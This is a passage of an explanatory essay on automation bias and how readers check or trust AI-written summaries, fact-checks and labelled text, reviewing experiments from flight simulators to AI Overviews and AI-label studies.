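The error rate is also hard to find out. To be 95% confident that an AI is below Lijo's threshold, a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no faults. For Ruth's 4% threshold, with checks that catch four faults in five, the number is about 90. She won't check that many, so she has to estimate *p* from something easier to get, such as the tool's reputation, her last few experiences with it, or a general belief about machines. The machine heuristic could affect how much she checks by influencing this estimate.

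### Why slant is different from error

If Ruth reads a single summary, it matters little whether it is wrong by accident or because the chatbot leans one way. The difference grows when she reads many. Suppose that she wants to judge the mill's health on some numerical scale and has the same chatbot summarize 25 articles about it. Each summary misses the truth by a random amount, the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. All the summaries may also lean the same way. She doesn't know the direction or size of this slant, and the standard deviation of the possible values is 0.5. If she averages *n* summaries, her uncertainty is

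√(noise² / *n* + slant²)

| Summaries read | Uncertainty if she assumes no slant | Uncertainty if she allows for slant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Random errors are as likely to be too rosy as too gloomy, so they mostly cancel over many summaries, but slant is the same in every summary and doesn't cancel. A reader who takes the chatbot to be neutral thinks she knows the mill's health nearly three times as precisely as she does after 25 summaries, and five times as precisely after 100. Assuming the machine is neutral therefore does the most harm to people who read a lot from one machine, including those who consider themselves well informed.

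Assuming no slant also leads a reader to stop too early. Suppose Ruth would be satisfied with an uncertainty of 0.3. If she assumes no slant, she will stop after 12 summaries. If she allows for slant, she'll realize that no number of summaries from this chatbot can bring her uncertainty that low. She would need other sources, and five summaries from each of five sources with unrelated slants would be enough.

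Other chatbots may have related slants. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Kuhle also calculates how shared errors affect summaries of research. If independent papers are right 80% of the time, a summary of the majority view is reliable only while fewer than 37.5% of the papers repeat one AI's answer. Above that share, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

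Someone who knows about a slant can sometimes remove it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of language models that judge pairs of answers and favour whichever comes first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels that preference. It does not cancel a preference for longer answers, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. Similarly, Ruth could ask for a second summary from the staff's point of view, but only if it occurs to her that the first one might have taken the owners'.

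Ruth may not find this out by experience. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who learn which sources to trust by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in which sources they trust, and can also make them overconfident. Ruth would therefore trust a chatbot whose slant matched hers.

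### More suspicious or better at judging?

Suppose an experimenter adds a notice to some texts and finds that readers accept fewer false claims. The notice may have made them better at spotting falsehoods, or it may have made them doubt everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells true claims from false ones, and the criterion is how suspicious the reader is of all claims:

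sensitivity = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(share of true claims accepted) + *z*(share of false claims accepted)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. If the notice cut acceptance of false claims from 60% to 50%, and of true claims from 80% to 70%, sensitivity would fall from 0.59 to 0.52, so readers would be no better at telling true claims from false ones. The criterion would rise from −0.55 to −0.26, which means they would be more suspicious.

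Whether the notice helps depends on how many claims are false. If 10 claims in 100 are false, the notice stops readers from believing one false claim but makes them reject nine more true ones. That is worthwhile only if believing a false claim is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a true one.

Real notices can have similar effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans whether they believed the claims in social media posts, each illustrated with a human-made or an AI-generated picture. Some participants saw AI labels on pictures and others saw none. Sensitivity was slightly lower with labels, at 0.41 compared with 0.47. The overall criterion showed no detectable change, but it combined two opposite shifts. With labels, participants were more doubtful of claims with AI-generated pictures, whether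 the claims were true or false, and believed more of the false claims with human-made pictures. They apparently took the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it only indicated how the picture was made.

A notice can also reduce misperceptions while making people more sceptical overall. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found both effects in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), which tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Raising sensitivity seems to take more than a notice. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts became better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones after training on 57 images. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36, with no significant change in criterion.

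Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar split for people who receive advice from an AI. They define reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with the person's own first answer. Then they calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do with the same information, and divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

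- reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom overall
- discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning about the AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

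Their definition also differs from the everyday one, in which accepting any wrong output counts as over-reliance. Even an ideal reasoner will accept some wrong answers, because the available information sometimes favours them, so accepting an error is not always a mistake in judgement.

### What the inequality leaves out

Even a perfectly rational reader can make worse decisions with AI advice than without it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a mild problem, a severe one, or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, it is worthwhile for her to gather more diagnostic information. The AI's advice can make her confident enough to stop gathering it, and her decisions can then be worse on average, even though she knows exactly how reliable the AI is. This can't happen when there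 are only two possibilities. The paper doesn't count the effort she saves, which she may value. Worse decisions after AI advice are not, by themselves, evidence that anyone was under an illusion about machines.

Each check also leaves a reader with less energy for the next. Zerhoudi (2026), in *PA-User*, simulated readers who accept, verify or discard answers from people and from ChatGPT. When the readers had limited energy that recovered between sessions, they verified 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% without the limit. The readers were simulated, and the size of the drop depends on the limit Zerhoudi set. Still, 2 minutes of checking is plainly harder at the end of a working day than at the start.

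The belief *p* can change for reasons unrelated to evidence. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should inspect the work of an AI doing a multi-step task, and time is the only burden it counts. It acknowledges that users also respond to how a company presents the AI, and that optimistic talk about test scores could lead them to stop checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues also leave out the satisfaction of getting something right.

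The inequality's largest omission is probably attention. It describes a reader who stops to ask whether a check is worthwhile, and many readers never ask. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news (by 1.12 standard deviations) when researchers asked them to judge it. People with this skill may still fall for false news, and the meta-analysis suggests that they sometimes lack the motivation to use it. Ruth would immediately spot the missing works council if someone asked her what the staff thought, but otherwise she may just read the four sentences and pick up the phone.

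## Automation bias when people search, read and check facts

Psychologists who study pilots use the term automation bias for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own looking and thinking. It leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it. Ruth could make both. Changing supplier because of the mistranslated *eventuell* would be a commission error, and overlooking the staff because the summary leaves them out would be an omission error.

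The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits and industrial control rooms, where engineers had installed computers to reduce human error. Researchers wanted to know whether the computers also led to new kinds of error.

### Eighty students and a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, compared people who had a computerized monitor during a simulated flight task with people who did not. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had the monitor, which announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor could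 miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Those with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them.

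The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Relying on it was therefore reasonable, and the mistake was failing to check the gauges as well.

Too much faith in the monitor doesn't explain the students' behavior well. The monitor was right 94% of the time, but students afterwards estimated about 82%. Someone who thinks nearly one instruction in five is wrong, and can check each one at a glance, should check. In the checking inequality, *p* was high and *c* was close to zero. Perhaps the students didn't care, since they took part for course credit and lost nothing by making a mistake.

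Professional pilots made similar errors, however. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This difference between what they said and what they did is a reason to be careful with surveys such as Pyae's, in which two-thirds of chatbot users said they double-check.

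### Why people stop looking

In the student experiment, participants who followed more of the wrong instructions were more likely to agree that the monitor let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of .66) and that it made their responses more accurate (.59). The researchers asked these questions after the flights, so the answers may partly be excuses. Like the maze studies, the experiment also had no opposing sides for the machine to favour.

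People also hand over work to other people. Skitka draws on research into social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. She cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did when working alone. This is a problem for her conclusion that automation bias occurs only in automated settings. She compared students who had a computerized monitor with students who had no help. To show that the effect was specific to computers, she would have needed a third group with a human assistant who called out the gauges and was wrong equally often.

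Her second experiment added a person instead of substituting one. She had 144 students fly with the monitor, either alone or with a co-pilot who was also responsible for watching the gauges. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people on their own. She also tried three remedies:

- Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.
- Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference either.
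- Teaching them about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59.

None of the remedies reduced omission errors, possibly because a wrong instruction gives people something to doubt, while a monitor that fails to announce an event gives them no reason to check at that moment. If the same is true of reading, a warning will help Ruth more with a doubtful sentence in the summary than with a paragraph the summary left out.

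Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and attributed the results to divided attention. Complacency, roughly watching a machine less closely than one should, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant correction and the monitor did not, so the students looked at the target. On this account, people can overlook a machine's errors without having any particular opinion of machines. Ruth, who has ten minutes before a meeting, might skim a colleague's summary just as quickly.

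### Reading has no gauges

Unlike readers, the student pilots had the correct answer on their screen and a gauge that moved into the red when something needed attention. Nothing warns Ruth when a summary leaves out the works council. To find the omission, she has to read the source, which, unlike the gauges, may itself be wrong.

Readers also seldom learn the truth afterwards. If Ruth changes supplier and the mill stays open, she will realize that the summary was wrong about the closure, but she may never find out that the staff had a different account of why the mill was in trouble. She can therefore learn something about a chatbot's errors from experience but very little about its slant, so she can still believe it is neutral after years of daily use.

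In many current AI systems, the closest thing to a gauge for checking an answer is a list of references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but were not told to look at the references. The researchers recorded how often they hovered over or clicked on one. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

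In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the lack of a link could explain why people didn't check. Here the systems supplied references, but the students seldom used them, even though they had been asked to judge accuracy. There were only 12 students, however, and they may have already known why leaves change colour, or judged that it didn't matter. Hovering and clicking are also only rough signs of checking. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, and a careful reader might open only one good source. Ouyang and Narechania suspect that people treat these systems as authoritative experts, but say this needs further study. If they are right, the students trusted the systems because they thought them knowledgeable, not because they thought them impartial. The students had no human-written answers to judge, so they might have ignored the footnotes in an encyclopaedia as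 well.

People also differ in how much they check. In the last of six studies, Lau and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about critical thinking in AI use reported checking more often and in more ways, and were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. The questionnaire covers willingness to learn how AI models work and where they fail, as well as verification habits, so the high scorers' accuracy may come from knowing more and not from checking alone.

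### What search summaries do to clicks

The best field evidence on whether people open sources comes from a study of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear on some search results pages. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while another group saw Google as usual. Participants generally didn't work out what the researchers had changed.

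About 42% of searches triggered a summary. In those searches, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it was there, a reduction of 38%. People who saw the summary were also a third more likely to click on nothing. For searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups clicked equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. The summaries didn't change how often people clicked on advertisements, how many searches they made, or how they rated the quality of the results and the ease of finding information.

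Agarwal and Sen also cite a 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, which found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. This observational data can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the question, since Google shows summaries for some questions and not for others. The random assignment in the browser experiment solves this problem.

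Most of the lost clicks probably weren't checks. Without a summary, people click on a result to get an answer. Once a summary has given them one, a click is more likely to be for checking it or finding more detail. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining 0.38 clicks were attempts to check. It does show that people see fewer original sources, which matters for slant even if nobody was checking. Someone who reads only the summary sees one selection of the facts and may miss a disagreement they might have noticed by opening two websites.

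The drop in clicks may have little to do with the summary being written by AI. It was concentrated in searches where the summary was at the top of the page, and the first three results lost the most clicks. A short answer by a human editor in the same place might reduce clicks just as much, but the experiment didn't test this. One hint that attitudes matter is that the drop seemed larger among older users and among those more comfortable with AI tools. But comfort is a broad attitude, and someone can be comfortable with a tool because it is fast.

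Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational interface, for every search. Many of these people dropped out, and many others tried to get round the extension. Those who stayed clicked on publishers' sites even less than people who used ordinary Google, but they were presumably the ones who liked AI Mode most, so their behaviour is a poor guide to everyone else's. The dropouts also show that many people would rather not hand the whole search to a machine.

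### When the machine is the fact-checker

Automation bias would lead people to accept an AI fact-checker's verdicts too readily. In experiments, they have also ignored verdicts that were correct.

Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed Americans a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An automated fact-checker then corrected the claim, stating that gun ownership had not changed. Before seeing the correction, 302 participants in the first study estimated how accurate such a system would be. Their estimates varied widely but averaged 70%, close to experts' assessments of the best systems at the time.

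After the correction, participants who supported gun control and had liberal views still believed the claim more than others did. People with more general trust in AI rated the fact-checker as less biased and more reliable, but they were not detectably more willing to give up the false claim. This does not fit well with the neutrality hypothesis, under which people who see a machine as unbiased should accept more of its output.

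In the second study, with 1,072 people, the researchers described the system as either 67% or 97% accurate. Compared with the 67% figure, the 97% figure reduced belief in the claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale and weakened the influence of prior views. Evidently people can use a machine's fallibility as a reason to dismiss a correction they dislike. But everyone saw the correction, and supporters of gun control would probably have found the claim more plausible from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how far the fact-checker moved either side. Everyone also learned that a non-partisan group had funded the system, which may have removed some suspicion of bias.

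In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how AI fact-checks affect people's judgments of 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked 2,159 Americans either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT, and some could click a button to reveal one. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones.

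The fact-checks did not improve discernment. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see them, a difference that could be due to chance, and practically unchanged among people who could choose whether to see them. ChatGPT had correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it had confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, wrongly called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 in early 2023, and it often replied that it had no information on whether an event had happened. Systems that search the web should do better on recent news, so the result is outdated as an assessment of AI fact-checking.

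The study is more useful for showing how people responded to wrong and uncertain verdicts. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline as false, belief in the headline fell by 12.8 points, a modest commission error. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. Readers may have taken the lack of a "false" verdict as some evidence that the headline was true, much as the student pilots took the lack of an announcement to mean that nothing needed their attention.

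When people could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them. The rest opened an average of 7.5 out of 40, although each took only a click. People who opened the check on a headline that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The check is very unlikely to have caused that belief, since it labeled the headline false. DeVerna and colleagues think some people had already made up their minds and opened it to see whether the AI agreed with them or to catch it making a mistake.

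A fourth group saw fact-checks written by a person, and their discernment rose by 18 points. These fact-checks always opened with a clear and correct verdict and then commented on the publisher's reputation. Most of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT had been least helpful. The researchers added this group a year later, at the request of reviewers, and didn't tell its members that a human had written the checks. The comparison is therefore between good fact-checks and patchy ones, and it doesn't show whether knowing that a human wrote a fact-check makes people more or less careful.

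### ChatGPT against a fellow student

Two experiments by economists at Osaka University did compare AI with a source that participants could identify as human: Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, and Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*. The table lists them with the other experiments.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What they compared the machine with |
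|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Missed events and wrong instructions followed | No help |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Use of references | Other AI systems |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on search results | The same page without a summary |
| Amaddio and colleagues | Belief in a corrected claim | The same fact-checker with a different stated accuracy |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Belief in headlines and willingness to share them | No fact-check, and different fact-checks by an unnamed human |
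| Fu and Hanaki (2024) | Weight given to advice | A fellow student's advice |
| Fu and Hanaki (2025) | Price offered for help | A chat with a fellow student |

In the 2024 experiment, 37 students read 30 Japanese news articles. Some were real, some were machine-written, and some began as real and continued as fake. For each one, the students estimated what percentage was real. They then saw another estimate, from ChatGPT for 20 of the students and from a fellow participant for the other 17, and could revise their own. Fu and Hanaki calculated how far each student moved:

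weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first answered 40, saw advice of 80 and changed to 60 gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight was about 0.18 higher for ChatGPT's estimates than for the other students', although the two sources were about equally accurate. Yet most participants said afterwards that humans would be better at the task than AI, so their behaviour did not match their stated belief, as with the pilots who shut down the engine.

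The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When someone's first estimate is close to the advice, the formula can give very large weights. A student who answers 49, sees 50 and changes to 60 has a weight of 11. Many researchers cap the weight at 1, but Fu and Hanaki kept these values and dropped only the infinite ones. In a sample of 37, a few such values could shift the average. The experiment also took place in a laboratory so that participants couldn't look the articles up, so it measured reliance when they had nothing outside the article to check.

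The 2025 experiment measured the preference in money. This time 158 students estimated how much of each article AI had written, and before each block of 11 articles they bid up to 500 yen for the right to discuss the articles with either a ChatGPT-based detector or another student. A computer drew a random price for each article. Students who had bid at least that much normally got the chat and paid the drawn price rather than their bid, so they had little reason to bid more or less than they thought the help was worth.

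Participants bid an average of 202 yen for the detector when GPT-2, an older model, had written the fake passages, and 207 yen when the newer GPT-4o had. They bid 87 and 110 yen for a chat with another student. After the first block, participants saw how much their answers had improved with and without help and bid again. Average bids rose to 213 and 244 yen for the detector and fell to 76 and 92 yen for a fellow student. Yet the detector improved accuracy no more than the other student did. Both kinds of chat improved answers less than rereading the article alone, and the students lost money on average by paying for either, losing more on the detector.

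This is fairly good evidence that people overvalue an AI's help compared with a peer's, and that feedback on their results doesn't quickly correct this. It is weaker evidence that people believe machines are neutral. The students may have thought ChatGPT was more skilled, since recognizing machine-written text sounds like a job for a machine. Some may also not have wanted to chat with a stranger for two minutes, just as the graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed preferred a chatbot because it didn't judge them. The study doesn't show how much the students would have paid for two minutes with someone more skilled than a fellow student, such as a newspaper editor.

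## The same text labelled human or AI: which do readers check more?

The students in Osaka followed ChatGPT's advice more than one another's, but the two sources also gave different advice. An experiment can isolate the effect of the stated author most clearly by changing only that and keeping the text the same. Suppose an experimenter gives 200 paper buyers the summary that Ruth read, with a link to the full article in English. The experimenter tells half of them that a chatbot wrote it and the other half that a trade journalist did. Both groups get the same omission and the same link, so checking is equally easy for them. If the journalist's readers open the article more often, by more than chance would allow, the stated author must be the reason.

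This design can test every link in the chain if the experimenter measures the right things. Asking who wrote the summary shows whether readers noticed the label, and asking how fair it is shows whether they think a machine has no side. Clicks on the article measure checking, and asking why the mill is in trouble shows who has accepted the owners' account. Most researchers have asked only how accurate or trustworthy the text seems, but readers can distrust a summary because AI wrote it without checking the article, and they then learn no more about the mill than readers who believe the summary.

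A third group that sees no author label is also useful, because "Written by a human" is an unusual label and could itself make readers wary. Without this group, an experimenter who finds a difference between the two labelled groups can't tell whether one label lowered trust or the other raised it.

### Paying for a check

In Buchanan and Hickman's *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?* (2023), participants read a paragraph by ChatGPT or by a person and could trust it, not trust it, or buy a fact-check. They earned a bonus for judging correctly whether the paragraph contained errors, and a fact-check guaranteed them a smaller bonus, as Buchanan explains in Economist Writing Every Day's *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023). Only participants who doubted their judgment therefore had a reason to buy one. The plan was for 450 people: 150 who knew the paragraph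 was by ChatGPT, 150 who knew it was by a person, and 150 who had to guess.

Readers who knew whether ChatGPT or a person had written a paragraph bought more fact-checks than readers who had to guess, and they were equally sceptical of ChatGPT and the person. Those who had to guess were more trusting when they believed a person had written the paragraph. In *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE*, on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan adds that the informed readers were less likely to trust their own judgement of the facts. She thinks people read differently when they have to consider from the start how a text was produced.

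The simple hypothesis predicts that people who know they are reading ChatGPT will buy fewer checks than people who know they are reading a person. This did not happen, but all the labels were true, so readers who saw different labels also read different text. Only the comparison between readers who were told the source and readers who had to guess it holds the text constant. With 150 people per label, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points in purchases. The paragraphs also raised questions of fact rather than slant. The guesses are hard to interpret too, because a reader who finds a paragraph convincing may conclude that a person wrote it.

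In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people recruited around a research campus read short news articles in three sessions. After each article, they could spend a token, rather than money, to see the headline and publisher of the report it was based on. They spent an average of 0.31 tokens per article with no notice about AI, 0.42 when a single line disclosed its use, and 0.46 when a longer notice described what the AI had done and stated that a person had reviewed the result. The single line did not lower their trust in the articles, so readers can apparently check more without trusting less.

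The rise may have another cause. Everyone read the articles without a notice in the first session, and the researchers had falsely said that tokens were limited. People who think tokens are scarce will probably save them early on and use them near the end, and eight participants said they had used one because they had reached the last article. The most common reason for using a token was interest in the topic, mentioned by 22 people. Nineteen mentioned trust, and only four mentioned the use of AI.

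These figures cover 34 people and leave out six who admitted they had missed or skipped a notice in at least one session. The notice was at the top of the article, and the researchers had told everyone to read it. Ordinary readers get no such instruction, so more of them would presumably miss or skip it.

### Editing a person's work or a machine's

Researchers also measure scrutiny by counting the changes people make to a text, as they have with translators who believe they are correcting human or machine work. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to each edit three research paper abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some edited the published abstracts, and others edited versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Editors could check each abstract against long extracts from the paper,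 shown beside it. They earned an extra $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random. About half of the editors knew whether the original author was human or AI.

The researchers measured edits by the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version:

| Average edit, in characters | Author not stated | Author stated |
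|---|---|---|
| Human abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI abstract | 245 | 211 |

When people didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed the AI ones less than the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and people who found an abstract readable edited it less. Fluent prose can therefore reduce scrutiny even when readers don't know a machine wrote it.

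Telling people whether a human or an AI wrote an abstract seems to have made them more lenient towards human work. Edits to human abstracts fell by 62 characters, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to deference and concern for reputation. Edits to AI abstracts fell by 35, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that people edited AI abstracts more extensively once they knew their origin, but its own averages don't support that. Even the drop for human abstracts is less certain than *p* = .045 suggests, because the test treated the three abstracts each person edited as if three different people had edited them.

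Editors sounded more vigilant in the interviews than the averages suggest. One of the six interviewees compared AI to an employee who "needs to prove itself before I stop rechecking everything". Another always double-checked AI text because language models make things up. But one who knew that experts had written the abstracts said that experts make mistakes too. Editors who knew whether a human or an AI had written the abstracts tended to make AI abstracts more compact and less passive, and gave human abstracts longer openings. But these edits did not differ reliably between editors who knew the source and those who didn't, so they probably reflect differences between the original texts.

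Among people editing AI-written abstracts, those willing to use AI made fewer changes when they knew AI was the author, while those unwilling to use it edited about as much either way. Sundar and Kim found a similar pattern with airline bookings, where a favourable belief about machines mattered only when a machine was present. But willingness to use AI is a broad attitude, and the researchers tried several characteristics, so one might have shown a pattern by chance.

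Counting edits is also a rough way to measure checking, because an editor can compare every claim with the extracts and change nothing, or rewrite every sentence without looking at them. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI abstracts edited by people who knew their origin and 71% of those edited by people who didn't, although the informed editors had changed slightly less. This difference in acceptance may also be due to chance, but if it is real, the informed editors chose their changes better.

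### What an AI label does to belief

Far more people have taken part in experiments on belief, and most of these have found that an AI label makes a text slightly less credible. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two with a total of 4,976 Americans and Britons. In one, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either their accuracy or how likely they would be to share them. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others a version by ChatGPT. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of AI headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. It had a similar effect on human headlines deliberately mislabelled as AI, so the label caused the drop, not the wording.

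The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount for true and false headlines. It made readers more suspicious but no better at telling true from false (in signal detection terms, it shifted the criterion but not sensitivity). The drop was also small, at 2.7 percentage points overall, compared with 9.3 for a label that marked a headline as false.

A British experiment that comes closer to testing slant found a penalty of similar size. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 people an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The sample was random, which is rare in this field. Some people read an article that gave only the benefits, and others read one that included the costs. For half of each group, a line at the end disclosed that ChatGPT had generated the article. This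 label reduced perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about equally for the one-sided and balanced articles. It seems the label did not prompt readers to look harder for missing arguments, or if it did, their ratings didn't show it.

People who saw the label were less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. So a reader can rate a text as less accurate and still be just as persuaded by it. A short explanation of generative AI before the article reduced the accuracy penalty, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half the people who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing of it. The accuracy penalty may be smaller today if familiarity weakens it.

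Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, gave 1,483 Americans an AI-written news story from an invented outlet and labelled it as AI-generated for some of them. Trust in the outlet was 5.5 out of 10 with the label and 5.9 without it. But readers who saw the label rated the story no less accurate and no more or less fair, where fairness included being unbiased and telling the whole story. If the label had activated the belief that machines are neutral, those readers should have rated the story as fairer.

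Toff and Simon expected people who distrust the news to see a machine as an improvement on journalists, but these people trusted the outlet about equally with and without the AI label. The label reduced trust mainly among people who generally trusted the news and knew how journalists work. However, the sample probably included few distrustful readers, and because the outlet was invented, they had no familiar journalist to distrust.

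The label seems to have a much larger effect when people compare two texts side by side. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues asked online workers to choose the better of two texts, one human and one AI, in three kinds of writing. In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), Haverals and Martin used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles. They asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched a given style. Both experiments had groups with no labels, correct labels and swapped labels.

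| Share who chose the human text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Wikipedia introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| Persuasive writing (Zhu and colleagues) | 49% | 64% | 32% |
| Literary passages (Haverals and Martin) | 45% | 52% | 39% |

For the literary passages, the gap between correct and swapped labels is 13.7 percentage points. For the news summaries it is about 37, even though the workers had the full article in front of them. Having to choose between two texts probably inflates these figures. If two summaries seem equally good, a slight preference for human work can decide the choice, so a preference that would lower a single text's rating by a fraction of a point can produce a clear majority.

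Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 language models. The labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as they shifted people's, which is a reason to doubt that a machine will judge a text regardless of its author. Neither experiment measured how carefully readers check a text, and a preference about literary style has little to do with whether a reader believes a claim.

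In an experiment in China, labelling posts as AI-generated made readers worse at telling true from false. In the spring of 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from correct information and four from rumours that an official website had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the platform had detected AI-generated content. Readers rated correct posts with the notice about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale, and false posts with the notice more credible.

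The researchers suggest that the notice made false claims seem objective, as the machine heuristic predicts, and made good explanations seem to lack human expertise. But they didn't ask whether participants considered AI objective, and four false posts are a narrow basis for a general rule. They also point to favourable attitudes towards AI in China, which could explain why Altay and Gilardi found no such pattern among Americans and Britons. Testing that would require running the same experiment in several countries.

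### Why a label draws distrust

An AI label usually makes people trust a text less, which is puzzling if they believe that machines are objective. This is partly because of what they take the label to mean. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". When it meant that AI had polished a journalist's article, or had drafted one from a journalist's sources, the label had no detectable effect. When it meant that AI had picked the topic and written everything, the effect was about the same as with no definition. Readers who get no explanation apparently assume that nobody supervised the machine.

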